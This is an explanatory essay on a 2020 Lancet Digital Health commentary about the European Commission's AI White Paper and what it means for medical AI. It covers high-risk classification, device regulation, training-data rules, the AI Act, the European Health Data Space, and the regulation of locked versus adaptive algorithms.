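# I. Glenn Cohen and co-authors on the European AI strategy and digital health

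## What the European Commission proposed for AI in February 2020

*The European Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a four-page commentary published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in July 2020, discusses how the European Union planned to regulate artificial intelligence and what the plan would mean for medicine. Its authors were I. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School; Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor of decision sciences at the business school INSEAD; Sara Gerke, a research fellow in medicine, AI and law at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center; and Timo Minssen, a professor of law at the University of Copenhagen. They thought the European Commission had done good work in setting out a European approach, but concluded that it would be harder to carry out in health care.

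### The three documents of 19 February 2020

The Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts European laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. On 19 February 2020 it published three documents on AI and data, none of which was a law or a draft law.

The main document was the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In the EU, a white paper is a policy document that sets out options and asks for comments before anyone drafts a bill. The Commission opened a public consultation on the paper with a deadline of 19 May 2020, which it extended within a week.

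In the second document, *A European strategy for data* (2020), the Commission described a single market for data, in which companies, researchers and public bodies could use data from across the EU under common rules. It planned nine shared "data spaces" for fields such as health, manufacturing, energy and farming. The Commission observed that public databases held a lot of sensitive health data that researchers often could not use, because nobody had set up a way to open it that complied with privacy law. It wanted to link health records, medical images and genomic information (the last for at least 10 million people by 2025), and to have 22 member states exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions by 2022.

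The third was the *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which covers how to prevent accidents and who pays for them. Under the EU's product liability rules of the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. The Commission worried that this proof could be very hard to provide for opaque software, especially when only the potentially liable company has access to the algorithm and the data. It asked for views on easing the burden of proof. For AI with an unusual potential for harm, such as driverless vehicles in public spaces, it also asked about liability without fault, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The report contains little about medicine beyond a remark that health care might deserve additional consideration.

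### Promoting AI and limiting its risks

The White Paper aimed to promote the uptake of AI through funding, research and skills, and to address the risks of certain uses through rules. The Commission devoted half of the document to each aim. Europe had invested some €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, against about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and the Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

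The Commission saw these aims as compatible. It argued, without giving figures, that lack of trust was a main factor holding back the use of AI, along with lack of investment and skills, and that clear rules would therefore speed up adoption.

The White Paper's first example of what AI can do is better health care, through more precise diagnosis and better prevention of disease. The Commission considered the technology in health care and transport mature enough for large-scale deployment, and wanted hospitals and other public services to start using it quickly. It promised talks with each sector on adoption, with health care among the first, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems. In a press release the same day, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), the Commission's executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager spoke of saving lives with AI-driven medical imagery that lets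 doctors detect diseases earlier.

But mistakes in health care can kill people. In her *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (2020), Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, listed health care among the sectors that called for particular care, along with recruitment, transport and policing. Her example of a biased system was a diagnostic tool that developers had built mainly on data from men and that doctors then used on women.

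The Commission accepted that existing EU law on safety, privacy and discrimination applied to AI in principle, but it identified ways that law might fail in practice. Opaque systems make it hard to detect and prove a breach. General product safety law covered products but not services, and so not health services. Outside a few sectors, it was unclear whether that law covered software sold on its own. The law also focused on the time of sale, although software can change afterwards, and it could leave responsibility unclear when someone other than the producer later added AI to a product. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

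### The two-part test for high-risk uses

The White Paper in effect proposes two levels of regulation, whereas Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five, from no rules for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Under the White Paper, high-risk uses of AI would have to meet new mandatory requirements, and all other uses would stay under existing law. A use would generally have to meet two criteria to count as high-risk.

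One criterion is the sector. The new law would list every sector where significant risks are likely, and the list could be revised periodically. The Commission suggested health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.

The other criterion is that, within a listed sector, the particular use of the AI must itself be likely to create significant risks. The Commission proposed to judge this by the effect on the people concerned, including any risk of injury, death or significant damage, any legal or similarly significant consequences for their rights, and any outcomes they cannot reasonably avoid.

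A use had to meet both criteria to count as high-risk, which would have excluded dangerous uses in unlisted sectors, so the Commission added exceptions. Recruitment, and other uses of AI that affect workers' rights, would be high-risk in every sector. So would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission said it might add further exceptions, for instance where consumer rights were at stake.

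Two systems in the same hospital show how the test works. The Commission itself used the example of appointment scheduling. Health care is a listed sector, so the scheduling system meets the first criterion. It fails the second, because a flaw in it will normally not pose risks serious enough to justify legislation: a patient turns up on the wrong day, and the hospital rebooks. The system is not high-risk. (The "normally" matters, though. If the software also ranked patients with suspected cancer by urgency, a bad ranking could do serious harm, and by the Commission's own criteria that use would presumably be high-risk.)

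The Commission did not work through the case of a program that marks possible tumours on a mammogram, but its criteria make this use high-risk. The sector is again healthcare. If the program misses a tumour and the radiologist relies on it, treatment may start too late, and the patient may die. Injury and death are among the effects that the Commission named. The law firm Covington (2020) likewise advised digital health companies that a health product with an AI component would likely be high-risk if it could affect someone's physical health.

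The Commission was less careful in its press release, where it gave health, policing and transport as examples of high-risk cases, as if the sector alone made them high-risk. Anyone who read only the release could have concluded that the scheduling system was covered too.

A footnote in the White Paper distinguishes between AI that gives specialised medical information to doctors, AI that gives medical information directly to patients, and AI that performs medical tasks on the patient. The Commission wrote that the safety considerations and legal implications differ, and that it was still examining them. A scan reader that reports to a radiologist is in the first group. If a phone app wrongly tells its user that a mole looks harmless, there is no doctor to catch the error. When a machine operates on someone, there may be no time for a second opinion.

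The footnote did not affect the test, which classes a system as either high-risk or not, and all three kinds of system could easily be classed as high-risk. The distinction between them might have mattered later, when regulators decided how much human oversight each system needed.

### Requirements, checks and a voluntary label

For high-risk uses the Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

- **Training data.** Developers would have to train their systems on data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous situations and unlawful discrimination.
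- **Records.** They would have to document the data, the programming and the training methods, and in some cases keep the data sets themselves, so that authorities could trace a bad decision back to its source.
- **Information.** Those who deploy a system would have to learn what it is for, under what conditions it works and how accurate it should be. People would also have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
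- **Robustness and accuracy.** Systems would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate them.
- **Human oversight.** This could mean a person who approves each output before it takes effect, a person who can review it afterwards, a stop button, or limits that designers build in from the start.
- **Special rules for particular uses,** above all remote biometric identification.

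The last item does not apply to the scan reader. The other five do, and oversight is the hardest of them to define. Having a radiologist confirm every finding before it enters the patient's file would fit the strictest form of oversight on the Commission's list. But the Commission's examples came from welfare claims, credit cards and driverless cars, and Covington complained that the Commission did not make clear what level of oversight would be appropriate in digital health.

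Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. For the scan reader, this would often be the developer for design faults and the hospital for faults in how its staff used the program. The rules would apply to anyone who supplied AI products or services in the EU, including companies based elsewhere.

Before a high-risk system went on sale, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it met the legal requirements. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithm and the data behind it. Von der Leyen compared it with what the EU already did for cars, cosmetics and toys. But the Commission thought that an advance check was poorly suited to some duties, such as the duty to inform, and that a system that kept learning might need more than one check. National authorities would therefore also monitor systems already in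 use.

The Commission suggested a voluntary label for uses outside the high-risk category. The maker of the appointment scheduler, for example, could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality mark to show customers. A company that used the label would have to follow its rules.

### What device law already required

Much of this would have been familiar to companies that made medical AI, meaning software that uses AI to help prevent, diagnose, monitor or treat disease. The EU already regulated such software under two 2017 laws, the device regulations. The broader one is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The other, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746), covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood or tissue.

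Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. The manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material show this purpose. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being is not a device. So the scan reader is a medical device and an ordinary appointment scheduler is not, and the Commission's two-part test separates them in the same way.

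A manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that its device meets the Regulation's requirements. It then puts the CE marking on the device, which allows it to sell the device throughout the EU. The amount of outside scrutiny depends on the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III). Manufacturers assess most devices in class I, the lowest, themselves. From class IIa upwards they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess conformity. Software that doctors use to decide on a diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so the scan reader would need a notified body's approval with or without a new law on AI. Its manufacturer would also have to keep collecting and reviewing experience with the product after the sale.

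In February 2020, the Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from 26 May of that year, but in April lawmakers postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation would not apply until May 2022. Companies were therefore still preparing for these regulations when the Commission raised the possibility of further duties.

The White Paper is ambiguous about how the new requirements would fit with existing sectoral legislation. The Commission wrote that sectoral legislation would continue to govern the matters it already addressed, and gave medical devices as an example. On the same page, it listed health care first among its examples of high-risk sectors, where the new requirements would apply.

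The two statements can be reconciled if device law kept what it already covered and the new requirements filled the gaps. Other passages support this reading. The Commission wanted the checks on AI to form part of existing conformity assessments, promised not to affect the powers of medical device authorities, and acknowledged that sectoral rules might need some updating. It did not, however, identify the gaps. A device must already be safe and perform as its manufacturer intends, but it is unclear whether this covers the accuracy of a scan reader or the data its developers trained it on. Covington noted that the Medical Device Regulation did not expressly mention AI, and judged that the White Paper's requirements went beyond it. The firm found it unclear whether or how the Commission would update the device rules. It also pointed out that a device manufacturer that buys AI from another company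 may not be best placed to meet some of the new requirements.

The risk categories did not match either. The Commission acknowledged in another footnote that EU legislation might categorise risks differently in areas such as product safety, but did not elaborate. The manufacturer of a class I device may assess it without outside help, but if the device also counted as high-risk AI, it might have needed assessment by a notified body. The Commission wrote only that such bodies "could" carry out the new assessments. EU lawmakers settled the matter only in the AI Act of 2024, using a different definition of high-risk.

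## The 2020 commentary: European values, European data and trade-offs

Cohen and colleagues praised the Commission's work but argued that its approach, applied to medical AI, raised challenges that could do harm if nobody addressed them. This account relies on the published abstract, which names three challenges. The first is European values and European data. The second is the update problem, or whether a regulator should approve only a fixed version of a medical algorithm or allow it to change. The third is new trade-offs, including some involving privacy, cybersecurity, accuracy and intellectual property.

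Cohen and his co-authors treated the Commission's work as an iterative process and did not ask it to drop the plan. They expected the approach to be harder to carry out in health care, where it would require carefully balancing core values, paying close attention to the details of both medicine and the technology, and considering politics and global competition. Competition matters because rules about training data also affect which foreign products European hospitals can buy.

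### What the White Paper said about training data

The European Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems to respect the EU's values and rules in the data they train on. It is unclear what this means for data such as a photograph of a retina. The Commission asked for broad and representative data, especially with respect to gender and ethnicity. It also suggested that the finished product should protect people's privacy while they use it, which is an odd requirement for training data because it doesn't address how the developer obtained the data. For privacy, the Commission mostly pointed to existing law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

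None of this requires data from Europe. But the Commission also wrote that if a system failed its conformity assessment because of its training data, the supplier would have to remedy the fault, "for instance by re-training the system in the EU". A company can use representative or unrepresentative data wherever it trains a system, so the location itself cannot matter here. Perhaps the Commission assumed that a company retraining in the EU would use European data, or that European authorities could supervise the work more easily, but it gave no reason.

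Foreign suppliers would have had to meet the same rules. They could have used a designated body in the EU for their assessment, or one in their own country if that country had a mutual recognition agreement with the EU.

In a hypothetical example, an American company offers a European hospital a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. The company trained the program only on photographs from American clinics. The program would presumably be high-risk under the White Paper, because a missed case could leave a patient blind.

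### The case for the data requirements and the case against

The American photographs deserve close scrutiny. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 review, describes a real tool for diagnosing this disease that was more accurate for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people because its training data were severely unbalanced. The review also warns that accuracy can change between locations, as patients, diseases and equipment settings differ. The hospital's patients may be older than the Americans, or at an earlier stage of the disease, and its cameras may come from another manufacturer.

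Fundamental rights are a further reason to check AI systems before they are sold. The Commission argued that a bias in an AI system can affect many more people than the bias of one human decision-maker, and without the social controls that restrain human behaviour. A check before sale also does not rely on patients to notice the bias. A patient whose disease the system misses would struggle to prove discrimination, because they see only their own result and not the pattern across thousands.

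*Regulatory Responses to Medical Machine Learning* (Minssen, Gerke and colleagues, 2020) compares how the United States and Europe regulate medical machine-learning systems, then turns to international questions. Three of its five authors also wrote the commentary. Its list of considerations includes data privacy, exportation, explanation and trade secrecy. It also separates bias in the training set from "contextual bias", since a program that reads every patient's photographs equally well may still not suit the hospital.

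Another of the five, Nicholson Price, wrote a separate article on that last problem, *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*. Price points out that developers typically train medical AI at leading hospitals, where the staff are experienced and the data are likely to be good. Other hospitals have less experienced staff and poorer data. The eye program might refer every doubtful photograph to a retina specialist, which works well in an American teaching hospital with a specialist on site. If the European hospital has a six-month waiting list, the same referrals could delay treatment for the patients who need it most, and adding more photographs of Europeans to the training data would not prevent that.

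The drawbacks are cost and delay. The company would have to find European photographs, pay doctors to label them, retrain the program and have it assessed again, and the hospital would go without it in the meantime. Lab Manager, a trade publication, reports a similar worry from a study of medical AI, that retraining a model for each setting may take a lot of resources and be hard to maintain. If the company used only European photographs, it would also have fewer of them, and a program trained on fewer examples may well be worse for everyone. Under the White Paper, though, the company could have combined them with the American ones. It could also decide that offering the program in Europe is not worth the trouble.

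How much that last outcome matters depends on what the hospital does now. In a made-up example, 100 of its diabetic patients have the disease, 80 of them light-skinned and 20 dark-skinned. Its specialists have time to examine only half of each group and detect the disease in everyone they examine, so they find it in 40 light-skinned patients and 10 dark-skinned ones. The program can screen everybody, and it finds 70 of the 80 light-skinned patients and 10 of the 20 dark-skinned ones. The example ignores false alarms, which would take up specialists' time.

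With the program the hospital finds 80 patients instead of 50, but all 30 additional patients are light-skinned. The program misses one in eight light-skinned patients with the disease and half of the dark-skinned ones. A regulator has grounds to refuse it as discriminatory, but also has grounds to admit it and insist on improvements, because more people would keep their sight. If the hospital had enough specialists to examine everyone, the program would be worse for both groups and the regulator would not face this dilemma. The White Paper's data requirements do not mention this comparison with existing care, which can matter a great deal in medicine.

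### Trade-offs between the requirements

According to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article from December 2025, another 2020 paper by Gerke, Minssen and Cohen listed data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property among the legal challenges of medical AI. The commentary presents such matters as trade-offs, a stronger claim because it means that a developer who does better on one may do worse on another. The White Paper's requirements conflict in several such ways, and the eye program would run into most of these conflicts.

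**Privacy.** The company has to know the ethnicity of the patients in its test data to find out whether the program works equally well for all ethnic groups. The GDPR treats ethnicity, like health, as a special category of personal data and restricts its use, with exceptions such as explicit consent. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, has published the view that under the GDPR developers should not be able to access such attributes, and so could not test whether a data set is ethnically representative. The exceptions make that view too strong, but a company that holds old photographs from thousands of patients may have no practical way to ask for their consent.

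Privacy rules can also keep local data out of reach. King's College London's *Personalised medicines progress blocked by GDPR* (2025) reports a letter to *Nature Medicine* in which Cristina Legido Quigley and other European scientists and clinicians complained that the GDPR was preventing machine learning tools from training on data sets. The letter gives the opinion of researchers who want more access and does not measure the law's effects. If they are right, though, European privacy law limits access to the European data that would make a foreign program fit European patients.

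The White Paper warns that AI can link data sets and identify people in them, even where the data sets contain no personal data. A book chapter, *Interaction of the Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR*, discusses the risk that AI devices collect and transfer sensitive data in ways patients did not expect and had no adequate chance to refuse. It adds that the same data can be important for safety.

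**Cybersecurity.** The Commission's requirement that high-risk systems withstand manipulation addressed a real weakness at the time. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection*, a 2022 review of cancer screening, reported that no known application had been optimised to resist deliberate deception, such as an image altered to produce a false result.

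Security also conflicts with the proposal that developers keep some training data for inspection. For the eye program, this could mean storing many thousands of patients' photographs for years after the company last needed them. Every stored copy could be stolen, and giving inspectors access creates another way for attackers to get in. The Commission limited storage to a "reasonable time period", which reduces the risk, but the data may be gone by the time someone discovers a fault that is slow to appear.

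A single accuracy figure can hide poor results for some patients. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that some chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions, such as an enlarged heart. In some cases, the best models in one setting were the worst in another, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. So the company could improve the program's average accuracy while the program got worse for some of the hospital's patients.

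Protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy. If the company removes each patient's age and medical history to make the photographs harder to trace, the program loses information that might have helped it. Under the White Paper, systems should be accurate "or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy". The company could then sell an imperfect program if it told the hospital how inaccurate the program was and for which patients, but it would again need ethnicity data to measure accuracy for each group.

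**Intellectual property.** Under EU law a trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Baker McKenzie's *European Health Data Space and trade secrets* (2026) notes that in the health sector this increasingly covers curated data sets, labelling methods and AI training data. An inspector would ask to see these same things. The White Paper's list of records also includes what the algorithm optimises for and how its designers set its initial weights.

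The Commission answered that authorities should make arrangements to protect trade secrets where necessary, but it did not describe those arrangements. Confidential inspection would help somewhat, since a company could show its data to an authority bound to secrecy without publishing them. It would not help the European hospital, which might want to see for itself whether the training data include patients like its own, or independent researchers who want to check the company's results.

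### The AI Act's data rules

*Article 10* of the AI Act, the general AI law that the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the training data of high-risk systems. The European Commission publishes its text online with the amendments of July 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the date from which manufacturers must comply with the article.

The article does not mention European values or require developers to use European data or train in the EU. It requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use, as far as the system's purpose requires. These duties apply to testing data as well as training data.

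This rule suits the American company better than the White Paper's hint about retraining. The company can keep its American photographs and add European ones, because the article allows a combination of data sets to meet the standard where no single one does. The reference to the contextual setting may also cover the problem that Price described, although data alone cannot shorten a waiting list. It is unclear how local the fit has to be, because Article 10 does not say whether "setting" means the EU, a country or a type of hospital. This matters to manufacturers, who normally want to sell the same product in every member state.

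Developers must also record where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must check the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against any they find, and identify data gaps that prevent compliance.

EU lawmakers addressed the conflict between bias checks and privacy with a narrow exception. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems (roughly, their developers) use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary. The European hospital in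 the example could therefore run its own check on the eye program. According to the law's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, the exception is meant to apply early enough for developers to check for bias before the main duties begin.

The recitals also carry over the original safeguards. In the 2024 wording, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. They must also record why no other data would have been enough. Deletion protects patients but makes it harder for an inspector to repeat the check later. The exception only permits the use of sensitive data, so it does not help if the American clinics never recorded their patients' ethnicity.

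### The European Health Data Space

A separate law, the regulation on the European Health Data Space, addresses the objection that Europe lacks accessible data. It grew out of the plans for shared data that the Commission announced alongside the White Paper. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), it entered into force in March 2025, begins to apply in March 2027, and reaches further stages in 2029, 2031 and 2035. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on it as of December 2026.

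The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, requires holders of health data to make them available for "secondary use", meaning purposes other than treating the patient. These data include health records, genetic data, data from medical devices, disease registries, clinical trials and biobanks. Individual researchers and very small companies are exempt unless their member state decides otherwise. Anyone who wants the data applies to a health data access body, a public authority that decides whether the purpose is allowed.

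The text allows the data to be used to train, test and evaluate algorithms, expressly including those in AI systems and medical devices, as part of research that benefits patients, health professionals or health administrators. So the eye company could ask for European retinal photographs, but it could not use them for advertising or to help an insurer set premiums. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that users receive data that are either anonymised or pseudonymised (with a code in place of the patient's name). The list of data that holders must share does not include ethnicity by name, although some health records will contain it. Member states may also add stricter safeguards for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps, so access may be easier for developers in one country than in another.

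The regulation requires holders to share data even when it is protected as a trade secret. They can identify the sensitive parts and explain why they need protection, but the access body decides what measures to take, such as a contract between the holder and the user. It must refuse access if it cannot satisfactorily address a serious risk of infringement, and either side can complain about the decision. Baker McKenzie says the regulation may shift informational power away from companies whose advantage lies in their data. The eye company could request a hospital's photographs and later have to share data from its own clinical studies.

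The EU is paying for some data collections directly. The European Commission planned to give developers access to 60 million cancer images by the end of 2026 through a network called Cancer Image Europe, and expected 15 member states to have a shared system for genomic data running by late 2026. Collections of this size weaken the argument that European data sets must be small, at least for cancer, though they would be of little help to a program that examines eyes.

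An American developer would also have to consider where to train its system. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, notes that EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only if the destination protects them to an essentially equivalent standard. If the company could not meet that standard in the United States, it might have to train on the European photographs inside the EU, as the White Paper had suggested for systems that failed their assessment.

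## Regulating medical AI that changes after approval, 2019 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues listed the update problem, the choice of what to do when a program changes after assessment, among the challenges that the Commission's approach would face in medicine. If the American company retrained its eye program on European photographs, nobody outside the company would have assessed the new version, because the notified body had assessed only the old one. The company could submit the new version for another assessment or keep selling the old one. If the law allowed it, the program could also keep learning from the hospital's own patients, and the hospital would then have a slightly different program every week.

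The name comes from an article in *Science* that three of the four had co-written a few months earlier. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) pointed out that drugs and ordinary devices rarely raise the question, since a pill, for example, does not learn from the people who take it. They were responding to proposals from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, and thought other countries might copy those proposals.

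### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes as it processes new data. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a book chapter on American and European device law, places products on a spectrum between the two. A manufacturer can still improve a locked algorithm, but its staff must retrain and test it themselves before releasing a new locked version.

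With a locked algorithm, the hospital gets exactly what the regulator examined, but the algorithm repeats its mistakes until someone replaces it, and the manufacturer may be slow to do so. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, pointed out that another FDA review takes money and effort. Applying for an update also signals that the current version has a weakness, which is awkward for the company if the FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to review it.

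An adaptive algorithm can correct its mistakes without waiting for a review, but it may also pick up new ones. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 article on monitoring and updating medical algorithms, warns that any modification may make performance worse. Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update lowered the eye program's detection rate by half a percentage point, a routine test might miss each drop, but after two years the rate would be 12 points lower than when the regulator approved the program. For this reason, the *Lifecycle Regulation* chapter proposes regular audits, or an approval that expires automatically after, say, five years.

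Regulators have mostly approved locked versions of medical AI. According to Gerke and colleagues, every AI device the FDA had authorised by April 2020 was locked. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025) reports that the Chinese and Japanese regulators also tend to approve locked versions. In October 2026, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, still described most medical AI in use as effectively locked.

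### Concept drift, covariate shift and instability

Babic and colleagues argued in 2019 that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks of medical AI. They named three such risks: concept drift, covariate shift and instability. Babic and Cohen, writing with other colleagues, returned to these risks with medical examples in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025).

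Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a patient's data and the outcome that an algorithm predicts. The 2025 paper gives the example of a triage tool that developers test on general hospital patients and a hospital then uses to manage the queue for intensive care. A certain combination of age and blood pressure might mean a 5% risk of death among general patients but a 20% risk among those already ill enough to be considered for intensive care, for whom the tool would still report 5%.

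With covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same but the mix of patients changes. The example here is a blood glucose monitor trained on younger, obese men and then used by older men who are not obese. Even if diabetes is equally common in both groups, the software's accuracy may deteriorate because it now receives combinations of data that were rare in training.

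An algorithm is unstable if it gives very different results for medically similar patients. The 2025 paper describes a skin cancer program that has learned to rely on strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it gives more false alarms for pale patients than for darker-skinned patients with equally harmless moles. The program violates what computer scientists call a Lipschitz condition, which requires that the results for two patients differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between their data.

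Locking the algorithm does not prevent this. The triage tool goes wrong although nobody has altered its code, and an adaptive version might have detected the change and corrected itself. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, a 2021 article, also observes that locked algorithms are not inherently safer and can do more harm than adaptive ones if their training data are out of date. This is a good reason not to treat locked algorithms as the safe default, but a weaker reason to ignore the distinction, because only adaptive algorithms can harm patients through a bad automatic update.

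Performance will decay faster in some algorithms than in others. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a 2025 study of a tool the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide, found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019. The researchers still recommended regular audits, and they expected that drift could be greater where patients are more diverse or care changes quickly.

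### Continuous monitoring

Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on plans that manufacturers write in advance for future changes. Regulators and companies would together monitor how a system performs in different places as conditions change. *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, a news release from INSEAD, the business school where two of the authors worked, adds that AI systems might one day monitor each other. Gerke and colleagues, citing the *Science* article, listed more ordinary tools: periodic retraining, inspections of the software and its use, and statistics that would show whether doctors' treatment decisions were drifting.

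The 2025 paper found that the FDA's existing surveillance was a poor substitute. The researchers linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the agency's main database of adverse events to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products, and none gave the location of the event. Two reports recorded deaths, both described in the text as unrelated to the device.

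Even with better paperwork, reports about individual patients cannot reveal some kinds of failure. Suppose an algorithm gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The algorithm is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A useless product may also generate no reports, because doctors who find that a triage tool doesn't help them may stop looking at it.

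Babic, Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions of use. They also proposed that manufacturers check for instability, for instance by comparing pairs of similar patients. They concede that a patient population can change without the manufacturer noticing. Finding out the right answers is also difficult in practice. A patient whom the eye program classifies as healthy might go a year without another eye exam, so the hospital would have to pay specialists to re-examine a sample of such patients.

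### The patient monitor and the system view

In April 2020, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system in which the software works, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who react to the output and the insurers who pay.

Their main example came from a 2019 FDA discussion paper. In it, a program reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and alerts staff when the patient starts to become unstable. After the manufacturer retrains it on more data, the program detects the same share of unstable patients and has the same false-alarm rate, but it can alert staff 15 minutes before the instability begins.

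An update that makes an alert sound 15 minutes earlier can leave some patients worse off. A nurse who answers the old alert finds a patient whose blood pressure is falling, but a nurse who answers the new one may find a patient who seems fine. After several such visits, staff may begin to discount the alerts. Suppose 100 patients become unstable and both versions sound the alert for 90 of them, but staff act in time on 85 of the old alerts and only 65 of the new ones. With the update, 65 patients get help 15 minutes sooner, but 20 who would have got help in time no longer do.

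Whether the update is worth having then depends on how much those 15 minutes matter, which the program's error rates don't show. To find out, the company would have to watch nurses and doctors use the new version, preferably on a real ward. The figures here are invented, and Gerke and colleagues raised the discounting only as a possibility. They had no evidence that staff would behave this way, and staff might equally use the extra time well.

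Insurers can have a similar effect. A regulator might approve a program on the understanding that the doctor can always overrule it, but doctors may rarely do so if the insurer pays only for the treatment the program recommends. Gerke and colleagues concluded that a more autonomous system can be easier to predict, a result they called perhaps paradoxical. If no human were involved, a regulator could check an update by running it on a reference set of patients.

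Regulators who fully adopted the system view would approve software for a particular hospital, perhaps with named and trained users, after studying the hospital's staffing, its insurers and the local liability law. The approval would be provisional, because any of these can change while the software stays locked. The closest precedent in the paper is the British fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics for mitochondrial replacement and then approves each patient's treatment separately. That scheme covers only two rare techniques, whereas medical AI includes far more products.

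Gerke and colleagues admitted that such a system was "out of reach for today's regulators". They cited a lack of expertise and resources, political obstacles and the difficulty of controlling human behaviour. They also thought a full change might be undesirable because it could limit innovation. The FDA also holds that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Gerke and colleagues recommended smaller steps, such as trials in the settings where hospitals will use the software, fuller studies of how staff react to it, and compulsory training. The FDA had already required a training programme for IDx-DR, software for diabetic eye disease that it authorised in 2018.

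### Evidence from breast screening

The system-view paper used older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms as a cautionary case. In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, offered financial incentives to use it. American clinics had been using such software for years when a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that radiologists did no better with it than without it, and in some ways did worse. Gerke and colleagues attributed this to how the radiologists interacted with the software.

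In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported a much better result in *The Lancet*, from a Swedish trial of newer software. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

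The trial tested both the software and the way the clinic used it. The software estimated the risk in each mammogram, and the clinic used that estimate to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. This is close to the kind of test that Gerke and colleagues had asked for, and it shows that a health service can run one on a very large scale.

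The two cases don't show how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from a better procedure, since both had changed. The American case shows that software can enter routine use, with public funding, before anyone establishes that it helps. The Swedish result holds for the version and procedure that the trial tested. The same benefit may not carry over to countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Manufacturers can't run a trial of 106,000 women for each update, because counting the cancers that appear between screenings takes years, and the software would have changed again by the end.

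### European rules on later changes

The White Paper warned that software updates and machine learning can create risks that were absent when a product went on sale, and that existing law did not deal with them adequately. The European Commission wrote that high-risk systems that learn from experience "may require repeated assessments" over their lifetime, but the White Paper does not specify how often, or what kind of change should trigger one. An adaptive algorithm would be impossible to sell if every change required a new assessment, but the assessments would mean little if the manufacturer alone decided when they were needed.

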